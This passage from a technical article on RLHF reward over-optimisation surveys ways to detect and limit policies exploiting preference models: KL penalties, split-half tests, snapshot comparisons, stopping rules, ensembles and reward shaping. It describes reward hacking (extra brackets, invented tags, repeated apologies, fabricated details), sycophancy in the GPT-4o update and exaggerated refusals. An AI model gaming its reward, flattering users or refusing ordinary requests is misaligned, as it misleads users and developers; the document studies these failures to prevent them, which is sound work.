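| Language-model judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language-model judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Checking program, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
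| Checking program, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |

The penalty helped in every experiment with a preference model or a language-model judge. Without it, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained against the judge lost almost all its ability to solve the problems. Unpenalised policies trained against this judge learned to raise their scores with extra brackets and invented HTML tags.

These results seem to contradict Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty acts like early stopping. In their preference-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues used early stopping both with and without the penalty, and the penalty still produced better policies. The training algorithm may explain the difference. Their algorithm made only one update per batch of responses, so it lacked PPO's restraint on each update, which left more room for the penalty to improve the policy. They also searched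 for the best λ at each policy size, and did not compare true quality at equal divergence.

A penalty can also complement a better reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* found that combining a small KL penalty with an ensemble of preference models prevented over-optimisation under PPO without reducing performance. Ackermann and colleagues improved on a fixed penalty in most of their summarisation experiments by periodically resetting the reference policy.

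### Training without a KL term

Several recent recipes for training on mathematics and other checkable tasks have no KL penalty. *DAPO* is one, and Ackermann and colleagues also name GLM-4.5 and Olmo. Wang and colleagues cite another 2025 project that improved reasoning using plain PPO, rule-based rewards and no KL term. According to Ackermann and colleagues, however, the developers of Kimi kept the penalty because it made training more stable.

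When responses are long and the reward has a maximum, the KL penalty can exceed any possible gain in reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, then at λ = 0.05 the penalty is greater than the maximum reward once the KL divergence passes 20 nats. Divergence adds up over tokens, so long solutions can easily pass that point.

The penalty is also less necessary with such rewards. Unlike a preference model, a program that compares the final answer with the correct one works equally well however far the policy has moved from the reference policy. The success of these recipes is therefore poor evidence that developers can drop the penalty when training against a preference model. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, removing the penalty improved or barely changed the results with a checking program, but worsened them with the other two kinds of reward.

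Even when a program checks the answers, training without a penalty isn't always safe. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on harder mathematics problems without regularisation, overall accuracy rose from 46.3% to 54.8%. But on the questions that the starting model had found hardest, accuracy reached 15.2% after 250 steps and then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. Over the same period, accuracy on the easiest questions, where reward was easiest to earn, rose from 87.0% to 87.9%.

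Many training runs combine checkable tasks with open-ended ones that need a preference model. A developer can remove the KL penalty for the checkable tasks and keep it for the rest. Both kinds of task train the same parameters, so training on mathematics can also change how the policy writes open-ended answers. The developer should therefore measure K separately on the open-ended prompts.

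## Detecting over-optimisation during a training run

The training curve can't show when over-optimisation begins, because the proxy reward rises both when the policy improves and when it exploits the preference model. To tell these apart, a developer needs a measure of quality that training does not optimise. A second preference model can provide one at every checkpoint with little extra compute. Human comparisons are more reliable but slower, and reading the responses can reveal faults that both methods miss.

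### The split-half test

The test uses the comparisons that the developer already has:

1. Divide the comparisons into two halves, keeping all those from one conversation together.
2. Train a separate preference model on each half, with the same settings.
3. Train the policy against one of them, the training preference model.
4. At regular checkpoints, sample responses to a fixed set of held-out prompts and score them with both models. The one that plays no part in training is the test preference model.
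5. Subtract from each model's scores its average on a common set of texts, since the zero point of a score is arbitrary, and plot the two curves.

If both preference models' scores rise together, both halves of the data support the improvement. If only the training preference model's score keeps rising, the policy is probably exploiting errors that the other model does not share.

Bai and colleagues ran the test with about 70,000 comparisons in each half. They trained policies of seven sizes and scored each with test preference models of seven sizes. The training and test scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the training preference model gave the higher average score. Every policy showed this pattern. Bai and colleagues concluded that preference models become less robust as the policy's scores rise.

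The 150,000-sample figure may not apply to other runs. Bai and colleagues limited responses to 32 tokens in this experiment, so the policies could not exploit a preference for long answers.

Splitting the data also weakens both preference models. By the accuracy formula for helpfulness data, halving the number of comparisons lowers accuracy by about one percentage point, so the gap will probably appear earlier than it would with a model trained on all the data. A developer can therefore run the split-half test before the full run and use the KL divergence at which the gap appears as a cautious limit.

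### Reading the gap

It helps to express the gap as the share of the gain that the second model does not confirm:

unconfirmed share = 1 − (gain in test score)/(gain in training score).

Suppose the training score has risen by 2.0 points since the start of the run and the test score by 1.4, so 30% of the training gain is unconfirmed. If the gains at the previous checkpoint were 1.5 and 1.3, the training score has since risen by 0.5 points and the test score by only 0.1, so 80% of the latest training gain is unconfirmed. Measuring the unconfirmed share over the latest interval gives an earlier warning than measuring it since the start, but is noisier.

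Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, used the same ratio with a gold reward in place of the test score. They trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters against preference models of similar size, with a KL penalty. The gold reward was the average score from two 8-billion-parameter preference models. In one run, it peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat until training ended at step 600. The unconfirmed share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at the end, and almost all the proxy reward gained after the peak came with no matching gain in gold reward. Because the gold reward never fell significantly, a developer who waits for a clear fall in quality may never stop such a run.

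A gap alone doesn't prove over-optimisation. In the earlier example of normally distributed noise, true quality rises by 0.64 points for every point of proxy reward. The table shows the scores the test preference model would give if the two models shared none, half or all of the noise variance.

| Noise shared by the two models | Gain in training score | Gain in test score | Gain in true quality |
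|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Half | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

In each row, the ratio between the two scores stays constant throughout the run. A constant proportional gap from the start is therefore a sign of ordinary noise, while a growing one suggests that the policy has found something to exploit.

The last row also shows that the test can't detect errors common to both models. Close agreement early in Anthropic's runs could mean that the errors were small or that both models made the same ones. Bai and colleagues call their experiments inconclusive for this reason. Roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of their data, so a random split would put the same people's preferences in both halves. If those people like responses with broken web links, both preference models will probably learn to score those responses highly.

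Putting different labellers in each half and building the two models on different pretrained language models should each make the second model more independent. Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that preference models make correlated errors when they share pretraining. In their experiments, preference models also overrated responses from their own model family by about 0.1 standard deviations. This bias didn't help the policy exploit the preference model further, so measuring gains from the start of the run largely removes it.

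The test preference model must not influence training, or the policy may learn to satisfy it too. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues checked responses against the gold reward whenever two preference models disagreed by more than a fixed threshold, and penalised those whose reward was too far above what the gold reward justified. They found slightly more responses than expected just below the threshold, though the difference from a control condition could be due to chance. They had set the threshold to catch 5% of the starting policy's responses, but it caught 8.2% during training because the policy had changed.

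### Are larger preference models harder to exploit?

Bai and colleagues concluded from the split-half experiments that larger preference models are more robust. They used the two series of runs described earlier, one with a 52-billion-parameter preference model for every policy and one with a preference model the same size as each policy.

The matched series can't isolate the effect of preference model size, because a 13-million-parameter policy trained against a 13-million-parameter preference model may do badly because the policy is small. Comparing policies of the same size across the two series is fairer. The policies trained against small preference models eventually scored poorly, but they were scored by a 52-billion-parameter model, which probably shared more errors with the large training preference model than with the small ones. That would make the large one look better.

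They also used test preference models of each size to score policies of each size after 200,000 training samples. Larger test models separated the policies more clearly. This suggests that larger models are better judges, but it doesn't show that they are harder for a policy to exploit. Some of the separation may also come from larger models giving more widely spread scores, which subtracting the mean does not correct.

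Gao and colleagues provide the cleaner test, because they varied the proxy's size while keeping the policy's fixed. True quality peaked later with larger proxies, which is good evidence that size itself helps, at least up to 3 billion parameters and with consistent labels. But a larger proxy can also learn the errors that human labellers make consistently, so size won't necessarily protect against them.

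Training the preference model on more data also reduces the unconfirmed share. With best-of-64 sampling, Wang and colleagues found that it fell from 42% with 5,000 training pairs to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000.

### Asking people to compare snapshots

The more rigorous test is to save snapshots of the policy during training, including the starting point, and have people compare them. At Anthropic, crowdworkers chatted with two snapshots at once. Each snapshot wrote a reply at every turn, the crowdworker chose one, and the conversation continued from there. Bai and colleagues then used the number of wins to fit an Elo rating for each snapshot.

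If people prefer a later snapshot over an earlier one in 640 of 1,000 comparisons, for example, its lead is 100 Elo points, or 0.58 points of preference model score. If the preference model predicted a lead of one point, the lead measured from human choices is a little over half the predicted lead.

In Anthropic's weekly-updated runs, the preference model overestimated how much people's liking for the policy would grow. Besides the shift in conversations described earlier, Bai and colleagues suspected two causes:

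- Score differences may not add up. If B leads A by two points and C leads B by two, the scores imply that people would choose C over A 98% of the time, but the true figure is probably lower.
- The preference model may simply have preferred different responses from people.

To separate these causes, they computed the ratings in four ways.

| Rating | Conversations | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Held-out prompts | Average preference model score |
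| 2 | Crowdworkers' conversations | Average preference model score |
| 3 | Crowdworkers' conversations | Which reply the preference model scored higher |
| 4 | Crowdworkers' conversations | Which reply people chose |

Ratings 1 and 2 differ because of the shift in conversations. Ratings 2 and 3 are similar, so neither inflated score differences nor non-transitive scores seem to be the main problem. The gap between ratings 3 and 4 is the best evidence of real preference model failure.

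Even that gap may be partly an artefact, because the preference model always picks the higher-scoring reply, however small the difference. If one snapshot's replies were always half a point better, the model would choose them every time, but people would choose them only about 62% of the time, even with perfectly calibrated scores. A fairer version of rating 3 would draw each choice at random with the probability the scores imply.

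It takes many human comparisons to tell similar snapshots apart. With a lead of 0.1 points, people prefer the better snapshot 52.5% of the time, and it takes about 1,600 comparisons to put that rate two standard errors above 50%. A lead of 0.5 points takes only about 70, so it makes sense to have people compare snapshots that are far apart and to use the second preference model to monitor the steps between them.

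### Symptoms in the responses

Bai and colleagues believe the policies that kept recommending therapy to unhappy users were over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness. A policy can score very well on harmful requests just by recognising them and replying with little more than "I can't answer that", which is easier to learn than being helpful.

The data collection made this worse because each conversation continued from the reply the crowdworker had marked as more harmful. The comparisons therefore contained plenty of information about what to avoid but little about excellent responses to harmful requests, such as explaining the harm and trying to dissuade the user. Once the policy had learned to refuse, the preference model could not guide it towards anything better.

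The team reduced the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training, and planned to ask crowdworkers for the best response in future. A developer can watch for such an imbalance by plotting, for each type of request, where the policy's average score falls within the range of scores in the comparison data. If the average for one type is near the top of its range while another is still in the middle, the responses to the first type are worth reading.

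Exaggerated refusals can have causes other than over-optimisation. Llama 2 Chat became notorious in 2023 for refusing to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. Lambert attributes such failures mostly to developers being overly cautious at the time. If the preference labels favour refusals, the policy may be learning them accurately, and stopping training earlier would not correct the labels.

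Length and formatting are easy to track at every checkpoint. In one of Wang and colleagues' settings, the average response grew from 218 to 847 tokens. In another, removing headings, lists and similar formatting eliminated 35% of the unearned reward at the end of training, although formatting had contributed none at step 100.

Length and simple patterns such as formatting together accounted for at most half of the unearned reward, so a policy can exploit the preference model without a visible change in either. They can also change for good reasons. Formatting became more common during preference training in three public model families (Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3), and Lambert finds that the more formatted answers often keep the same facts and are easier to read.

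Repeated phrases are a clearer warning. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a preference model that had accidentally learned to give apologies high scores. The policy kept producing apologies until training collapsed. Counting the most common opening and closing sentences at each checkpoint would reveal both these apologies and the pleas for help that early summarisation models produced.

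Some symptoms appear only when someone tests for them. Wang and colleagues asked their policies 300 factual questions, and another 300 about studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist.

| Policy | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about things that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen, trained against Qwen preference model | 35% | 10% | 97% |
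| Qwen, trained against Llama preference model | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama, before training | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama, trained against Qwen preference model | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama, trained against Llama preference model | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Neither preference model could check facts. The Qwen model rewarded confident detail, so policies trained against it made up more details. The Llama model rewarded responses that seemed diligent, and policies trained against it explained how to look up the answer instead of giving it. The average gold reward on ordinary prompts did not reveal these problems because those prompts rarely include factual questions.

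The policy also stopped answering most questions that have an answer, so the fall from 83% to 17% in the last column doesn't by itself show that it became more honest. Such tests should therefore pair unanswerable questions with answerable ones, and harmful requests with harmless requests on the same topics.

Unusual responses can also be found automatically. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) use their preference model's internal representations to measure how far each response produced during training lies from the starting model's responses, relative to how much those vary. They flag a response if a distance that large would occur less than 1% of the time by chance, and use the share of flagged responses to measure reward hacking. In tests with four language models and 15 datasets, exploitative responses were consistently outliers,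 while normal responses from trained policies were not. The method requires a specially trained preference model, and GPT-4 decided which responses were exploitative, so a rise in flagged responses is best used to select responses for people to read.

### The GPT-4o update

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows that even people's preferences can be misleading. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes in the update, including a reward based on users' clicks, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

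Sycophancy did not grow in Wang and colleagues' experiments, where neither preference model gave extra reward for agreement. They suspect it would grow if one did. User clicks may have provided such a reward for GPT-4o, since OpenAI acknowledges that they can favour agreeable responses. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, which was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

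Before launch, the model did well in user trials, but expert testers had doubts about its tone and style. OpenAI followed the user trials and later called this the wrong decision. Users who compare two replies may prefer the flattering one, and the harm may appear only after many conversations. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a launch over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

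The case is weak evidence about KL divergence. OpenAI doesn't mention a KL penalty, report how far the policy moved or show how quality changed during training. Readers therefore can't tell whether quality rose and then fell, as in the experiments on over-optimisation, or whether an earlier checkpoint would have been better. They also can't tell whether a tighter limit on divergence would have prevented the problem. OpenAI attributes the problem to the mix of rewards, and a policy can become more agreeable without moving far from its reference.

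### When to stop

A simple automatic rule is to stop training when the score on an independent evaluation falls twice in a row, and keep the best checkpoint. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule in a simulation in which 60% of RLHF runs peaked and then declined. The rule stopped 99% of the declining runs and only 1.5% of the healthy ones. Evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computation, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%.

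Real runs are harder to judge than the simulated curves, which Zhang and colleagues designed to rise and then fall. On a plateau like the one in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, two consecutive falls may be only noise, because three equally good checkpoints with independent measurement errors will appear in falling order one time in six. The rule should therefore count only falls larger than the measurement error, and plateaus need a second rule.

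The following order of trust reflects the evidence above, with the most reliable signal first:

1. Expert review and targeted tests with known answers, including the paired questions. A serious failure here stops the run, whatever the other signals show.
2. Blind human comparisons of snapshots, using whole conversations.
3. The test preference model's score, separately for each type of request.
4. Length, formatting, repeated phrases and the share of unusual responses. These decide what people should read, and don't stop a run by themselves.
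5. KL divergence. Reaching the budget triggers a human comparison.

A rise in the training preference model's score is not evidence of quality, so the score is not a useful signal for detecting over-optimisation. If it stops rising, however, there is little reason to continue the run.

It is reasonable to compute the automatic signals on at least 500 fixed prompts after every 5% of the planned steps. A developer should pause the run if more than half of the latest gain in training score is unconfirmed at two checkpoints in a row. The threshold of one half is a judgement and should be adjusted after a rehearsal run. The signals will sometimes disagree.

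| Disagreement | What to do |
|---|---|
| Training score rises, test score is flat or falls | Pause, and have people compare the current snapshot with the last one at which both scores rose |
| Both scores rise, but people see no improvement | Stop and return to the last snapshot that people preferred, since the two models probably share an error |
| Test score is flat, but people clearly prefer the new snapshot | Continue to the next checkpoint, and retrain the test model on fresh comparisons |
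| People prefer the new snapshot, but experts find a serious fault | Stop, and don't release the model until a targeted test for the fault passes |
| Length or phrasing changes sharply, other signals look good | Read 50 responses, and repeat the human comparison with responses of similar length |
| Divergence exceeds the budget, other signals look good | Pause for a human comparison, and extend the budget only if people prefer the new snapshot |

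If the human comparison shows no clear preference between the snapshots, the earlier one is the better choice because it has moved less from the reference policy.

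## Making the reward harder to exploit

Stopping a run in time keeps its best policy but doesn't fix the preference model's errors, so the next policy can exploit them too. Besides using a larger preference model, more data or a χ² penalty, a developer can collect comparisons of the policy's latest responses, combine several preference models, or change how they convert scores into rewards or train the policy.

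The measured benefit of a repair can depend on whether researchers compare runs at their best checkpoint or their last. Some repairs raise the highest true quality that a policy reaches, while others only make the decline after the peak less steep. The second kind makes it easier to stop in time but helps little if the developer already monitors the run well.

### Fresh comparisons

The most direct remedy for a policy that drifts towards text no labeller has judged is to collect labels on that text. In iterated RLHF, the developer samples responses from the latest policy, has labellers compare them, trains a new preference model on the comparisons and retrains the policy. If the policy has learned to end its answers with a plea for advice, labellers see those answers in the next round and can reject them.

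Crowdworkers' ratings of the policies improved significantly over the weekly cycles that Bai and colleagues ran. The new comparisons also included many more high-scoring responses than the earlier data. In a separate test, crowdworkers preferred the final policy's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues advise caution about this figure, because nobody tried to provoke bad replies from the policy and the test may not represent real tasks.

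Weekly updates also add data, so the improvement could come from the number of comparisons rather than their freshness. Bai and colleagues tested this by training on two datasets of equal size with the same settings. One contained about 44,000 comparisons of responses from the original language models. The other mixed such comparisons with newer ones of responses from best-of-n sampling and the weekly policies. They report that the result supported their case for iterated training, so the source of the comparisons seems to matter as well as their number.

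### How much k rounds should add

Gao and colleagues used their PPO formula to predict the benefit of iteration. Suppose training covers a total distance d (the square root of the KL divergence) in k equal rounds, with a new preference model for each. One round covers d/k and gains

(d/k)·(α − β·log(d/k)).

Adding up k such rounds gives

R = d·(α − β·log d + β·log k),

which is β·d·log k more than a single round would gain over the same distance. The extra term contains β but not α. Iteration therefore reduces the losses from unfamiliar responses, which Gao and colleagues associate with β, but not the losses from independent noise.

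Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at k times the original distance, or k² times the KL divergence, and k times the original height. The table uses the earlier illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.4.

| Rounds | Gold reward at 20 nats | K at the peak | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 20 nats | 1.8 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 80 nats | 3.6 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 321 nats | 7.2 |

The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up. Gao and colleagues base the second assumption on how K grew during their runs. It is plausible if every round pushes the policy in much the same direction. If a new preference model pushes it in an unrelated direction, the divergences add up instead, so two rounds of 5 nats each would take the policy to about 10 nats, not 20.

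The formula also can't hold for many rounds, because log k grows without limit but the possible gain is bounded. If gold scores are roughly normal with a standard deviation of one, no policy can gain more than √(2 × 20) ≈ 6.3 at a KL divergence of 20 nats. With the table's coefficients, the formula exceeds that limit from 13 rounds on. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail once each round covers too small a distance, but didn't know how small.

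### Four rounds in practice

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of labellers. In each round, they added comparisons for 1,000 prompts and trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty.

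Iteration greatly reduced over-optimisation. In the first round, the gold reward fell below its starting level once the divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences, as long as each round restarted from the initial policy. The gold reward at a given divergence also rose from round to round, so its peak was higher too.

Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of using the accumulated data:

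- Train the new preference model on the latest comparisons only.
- Draw a sample from all rounds, keeping the dataset the same size.
- Pool everything.

Pooling worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats, but training the preference model then takes more compute with every round. The other two options used no more data than the first round and still did far better, which agrees with Anthropic's controlled experiment.

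For most methods, the gains became small after three rounds. Gao and colleagues' formula also predicts shrinking gains. At a fixed total distance, a second round adds 0.69·β·d, a third 0.41·β·d and a fourth 0.29·β·d. But this agreement is weak evidence for the formula. Wolf and colleagues' main results don't include fitted values of α and β, and their best method restarts from the initial policy each round, so the distances don't accumulate. Pooling also gives each new preference model more data, which should lower β.

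Continuing from the previous round's policy is closer to what the formula assumes, but it gave the worst results. The average gold reward did not rise above its starting level in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses, which leaves later rounds with few distinct responses to learn from. The rounds may also have been too long. Under the formula, a round adds gold reward only if it covers less than exp(2α/β) nats, or 148 nats in the example above, and a longer round makes the policy worse. The prediction applies to short rounds, so rounds that run past the peak are not a fair test of it.

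Starting each round from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final parameters gave steady improvement, but it did not fix runs that had badly over-optimised. A developer who wants to build on the previous policy should stop each round before its peak. Restarting is safer but discards the previous round's policy training.

Every method still showed some over-optimisation after four rounds. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores and found that they still grew further apart at high KL divergence in every round. This was only partly visible in the average scores.

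### Combining several preference models

Labelling every round is expensive, but an ensemble of preference models can be trained on existing comparisons. The models differ only in their random initialisation and the order of the data. If one model overrates a response by chance, the others will usually score it lower.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares three ways of combining the scores into one reward: their mean, their minimum, and their mean minus a multiple of their variance. In the following example, five models score three responses, and the variance has a weight of 0.5.

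| Response | Five scores | True quality | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Answer that one model overrates | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 4.0 | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| Answer that all five overrate | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 0.0 | 2.00 | 1.8 | 1.99 |

The mean still ranks the middle answer above the good one, because a single large error can raise it. The minimum and the variance penalty both put the good answer ahead. None of the three methods detects the error in the last row, where the models agree.

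The minimum has no extra setting to tune, but one model that underrates a good response is enough to discourage it. The minimum and the variance penalty both require the models' scores to share a zero point, so a developer should first centre each model's scores, as in the split-half test. Otherwise, a model whose scores were all ten points lower would determine the minimum every time.

The experiments used five proxies per ensemble, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. With 44-million-parameter proxies and best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, all three ensemble methods ended about 30% above the average single proxy when the labels were clean. With 25% of the labels reversed, the advantage was about 75%. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation in either case, but the mean over-optimised with noisy labels.

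Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Combining either with a KL penalty of λ = 0.01 did eliminate it. A single proxy needed λ = 0.2 for the same stability, and its final gold reward was significantly lower. The ensembles also helped when the proxies were as large as the policy or had more training data, so they can complement larger proxies and more data.

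Later results are less favourable. In the 2026 experiments that Wang and colleagues ran to test their robust method, gold reward peaked at 0.94 with the mean of an ensemble and at 1.00 with a variance penalty, compared with 1.20 for plain PPO. The earlier paper reported gold reward at the end of long runs, when gold reward under a single proxy had already fallen from its peak. An ensemble may therefore reduce the harm from training too long but not improve the best checkpoint. The two experiments also used different models and data, so the comparison is inconclusive.

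Wolf and colleagues built ensembles from the preference models of successive rounds. With 70-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores was no better than using the newest model alone. With 160-million-parameter proxies, by the fourth round, taking the mean or the minimum of the scores came close to the results of pooling all the data. Weak models may have too little useful information to combine.

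Ensembles are limited mainly by the errors their members share. Members that start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same labels tend to make the same systematic mistakes, such as favouring long answers. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports that reward model ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. As in the split-half test, using different pretrained models and labellers should reduce the overlap, but the developer must then pay for both, as well as for running every member on every response. Averaging the members' parameters into one model avoids the running cost but loses the information about where they disagree.

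### Rewarding the probability of winning

Reward shaping leaves the preference model alone and changes how its score becomes a reward. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend a reward that has an upper limit, rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their version is

reward = 1 / (1 + exp(r_ref − r)),

where r is the score of the policy's response and r_ref the score of a reference response to the same prompt. This is the Bradley–Terry probability that people would prefer the policy's response. If a developer uses several reference responses, the reward is the average of these probabilities.

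A policy that scores the same as the reference has a reward of 0.5. Raising its score by one point adds 0.23 to the reward, but if it is already five points ahead, another point adds only 0.004. Training therefore concentrates on prompts where the policy is not yet clearly better than the reference, and a response with an absurdly high score gets hardly more reward than a good one.

In the three-response example from the first section, with A as the reference response, the scores 0, 1 and 4 become rewards of 0.50, 0.73 and 0.98. At a KL divergence of 0.86 nats, tilting the policy towards these shaped rewards instead of the raw scores reduces how often it gives the bad response C from 29% to 21%, and raises its mean true value from 0.17 to 0.47. But C still has the highest reward, so a strong enough tilt leads to C in both cases. Shaping doesn't change best-of-n sampling, because the ranking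 stays the same.

Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy with PPO, using several kinds of reward shaping and some modified preference models. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of test instructions. DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers.

| Reward | After one pass through the prompts | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, for comparison | 50.0% | 50.0% |
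| Raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Score clipped around its running average | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Score from five preference models with averaged parameters | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Probability of winning | 70.8% | 69.4% |

The methods differ enormously at the end of training but very little at their best checkpoints. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which uses the probability of winning as the reward, doesn't improve peak performance. Its advantage is that the policy stays good for longer. The method remained robust over two passes through the prompts, while parameter averaging and minimum–maximum rescaling did not.

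Policies trained with the raw score, the clipped score and two other kinds of shaping began to exploit the preference model when the average proxy score reached about 6. With minimum–maximum rescaling and the probability of winning, the proxy score stayed below that level, so these two methods may work largely by slowing optimisation. Clipping probably failed because its limits followed the running average and so rose with the scores.

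The reference response is essential, but one per prompt is enough. Applying the same curve to the score without subtracting r_ref gave significantly worse results. Fu and colleagues argue that an uncentred score can start on a flat part of the curve, where the policy learns slowly.

Part of the benefit of shaping the reward may be specific to PPO, which trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. Very large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable. With GRPO, which has no critic, Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking even with raw scores, and the shaped reward was only slightly better late in training.

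They also prove that, among a class of rewards with the same expected value, theirs gives the policy gradient the lowest variance. This shows that using the probability of a win is less noisy than drawing wins and losses at random, but not that this probability is a better reward than the raw score.

### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Some exploits stop working when the answer changes slightly. If a policy exploits a judge by adding extra brackets, removing them can make the score collapse, whereas a good answer should keep its score when slightly reworded. Ackermann and colleagues use this difference to guide training by subtracting a penalty proportional to the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the expected reward changes with the policy's parameters.

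Their argument links the gradient to the preference model's accuracy in three steps:

1. Penalising large gradients leads training to flat optima, where small changes in the parameters hardly lower the expected reward.
2. At a flat optimum, the policy rarely produces two similar responses with very different scores.
3. If true quality changes only gradually between similar responses, every such pair is an error by the preference model. Fewer of these pairs mean fewer errors of this kind.

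Large score differences between similar responses also put a lower limit on the preference model's excess loss. Suppose similar responses never differ by more than half a point in true quality, but in 10% of the pairs the policy produces, the responses are similar and their scores differ by more than three points. The preference model's average loss on the policy's pairs must then be at least 2 × (0.953 − 0.622)² × 0.1 ≈ 0.02 above the lowest possible loss, where 0.953 and 0.622 are the preference probabilities for differences of three points and half a point.

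The proof covers a simplified policy whose actions are continuous and normally distributed, not text. It also assumes that true quality changes smoothly with some measure of distance between responses. This is doubtful in mathematics, where changing one digit makes a correct answer wrong.

To apply the penalty, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters a small distance along it and computes the gradient again on the same sampled responses. The difference between the two shows how the gradient is changing, and the update uses this to favour parameters where the gradient is smaller. In one set-up, generating responses took 7.4 seconds per step, while the extra gradient lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, so each step took about 1% longer.

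These experiments used gradient regularisation instead of the KL penalty. The table below compares its results with the earlier ones for the penalty, using win rates for the preference-model experiments and the share of correct answers for the others.

| Reward and policy size | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model, 0.5 billion | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Preference model, 1.5 billion | 27.6% | 29.2% |
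| Preference model, 3 billion | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Language-model judge, 0.5 billion | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge, 1.5 billion | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Checking program, 0.5 billion | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Checking program, 1.5 billion | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The method won every comparison. The preference-model experiments used early stopping, so they suggest that the method raises peak quality. However, two of their three gains are below two percentage points, and GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the preference labels and the final judgements. The experiments with a language-model judge provide stronger evidence because they measured quality independently by checking the final answers.

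Ackermann and colleagues also repeated the whole preference-model pipeline at 1.5 billion parameters, with new starting policies and preference models. Gradient regularisation helped most when the preference model was weak. In training on mathematics, it also made the policy less prone to neglect hard questions. Accuracy on the hardest group rose from 15.4% after 250 steps to 16.2% after 1,000, whereas it fell without regularisation.

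Errors that persist under small changes to an answer remain a danger. If a preference model gives higher scores to all long answers, adding or removing a sentence hardly changes the score, and the policy can settle on a flat but wrong optimum. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could then cause reward hacking and that a small gradient would be falsely reassuring, but they did not observe this in their experiments.

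### Moving the reference policy

Reference resets are a less direct way to reach flat optima. The developer trains with an ordinary KL penalty and, at regular intervals, replaces the reference policy with the current policy.

In theory, this only weakens the penalty. If each of i rounds reached its exact optimum, the result would be

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(i·r(y)/λ),

which is the tilted policy for a coefficient of λ/i. In the three-response example, four rounds at λ = 2 would end at the policy for λ = 0.5, which gives the bad response C 90% of the time.

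Resets did much better than a weak penalty. Ackermann and colleagues trained summarisation policies with a gold model as the judge. The table gives win rates against reference summaries, and both columns use GRPO.

| Policy | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

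For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, no fixed value of λ matched the resets, so the benefit must come from the path training takes, not from the theoretical optimum. After each reset, the gradient grew sharply and the reward rose. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, and the preference model's loss on the policy's current responses fell with it. The next round therefore started where the preference model was more accurate.

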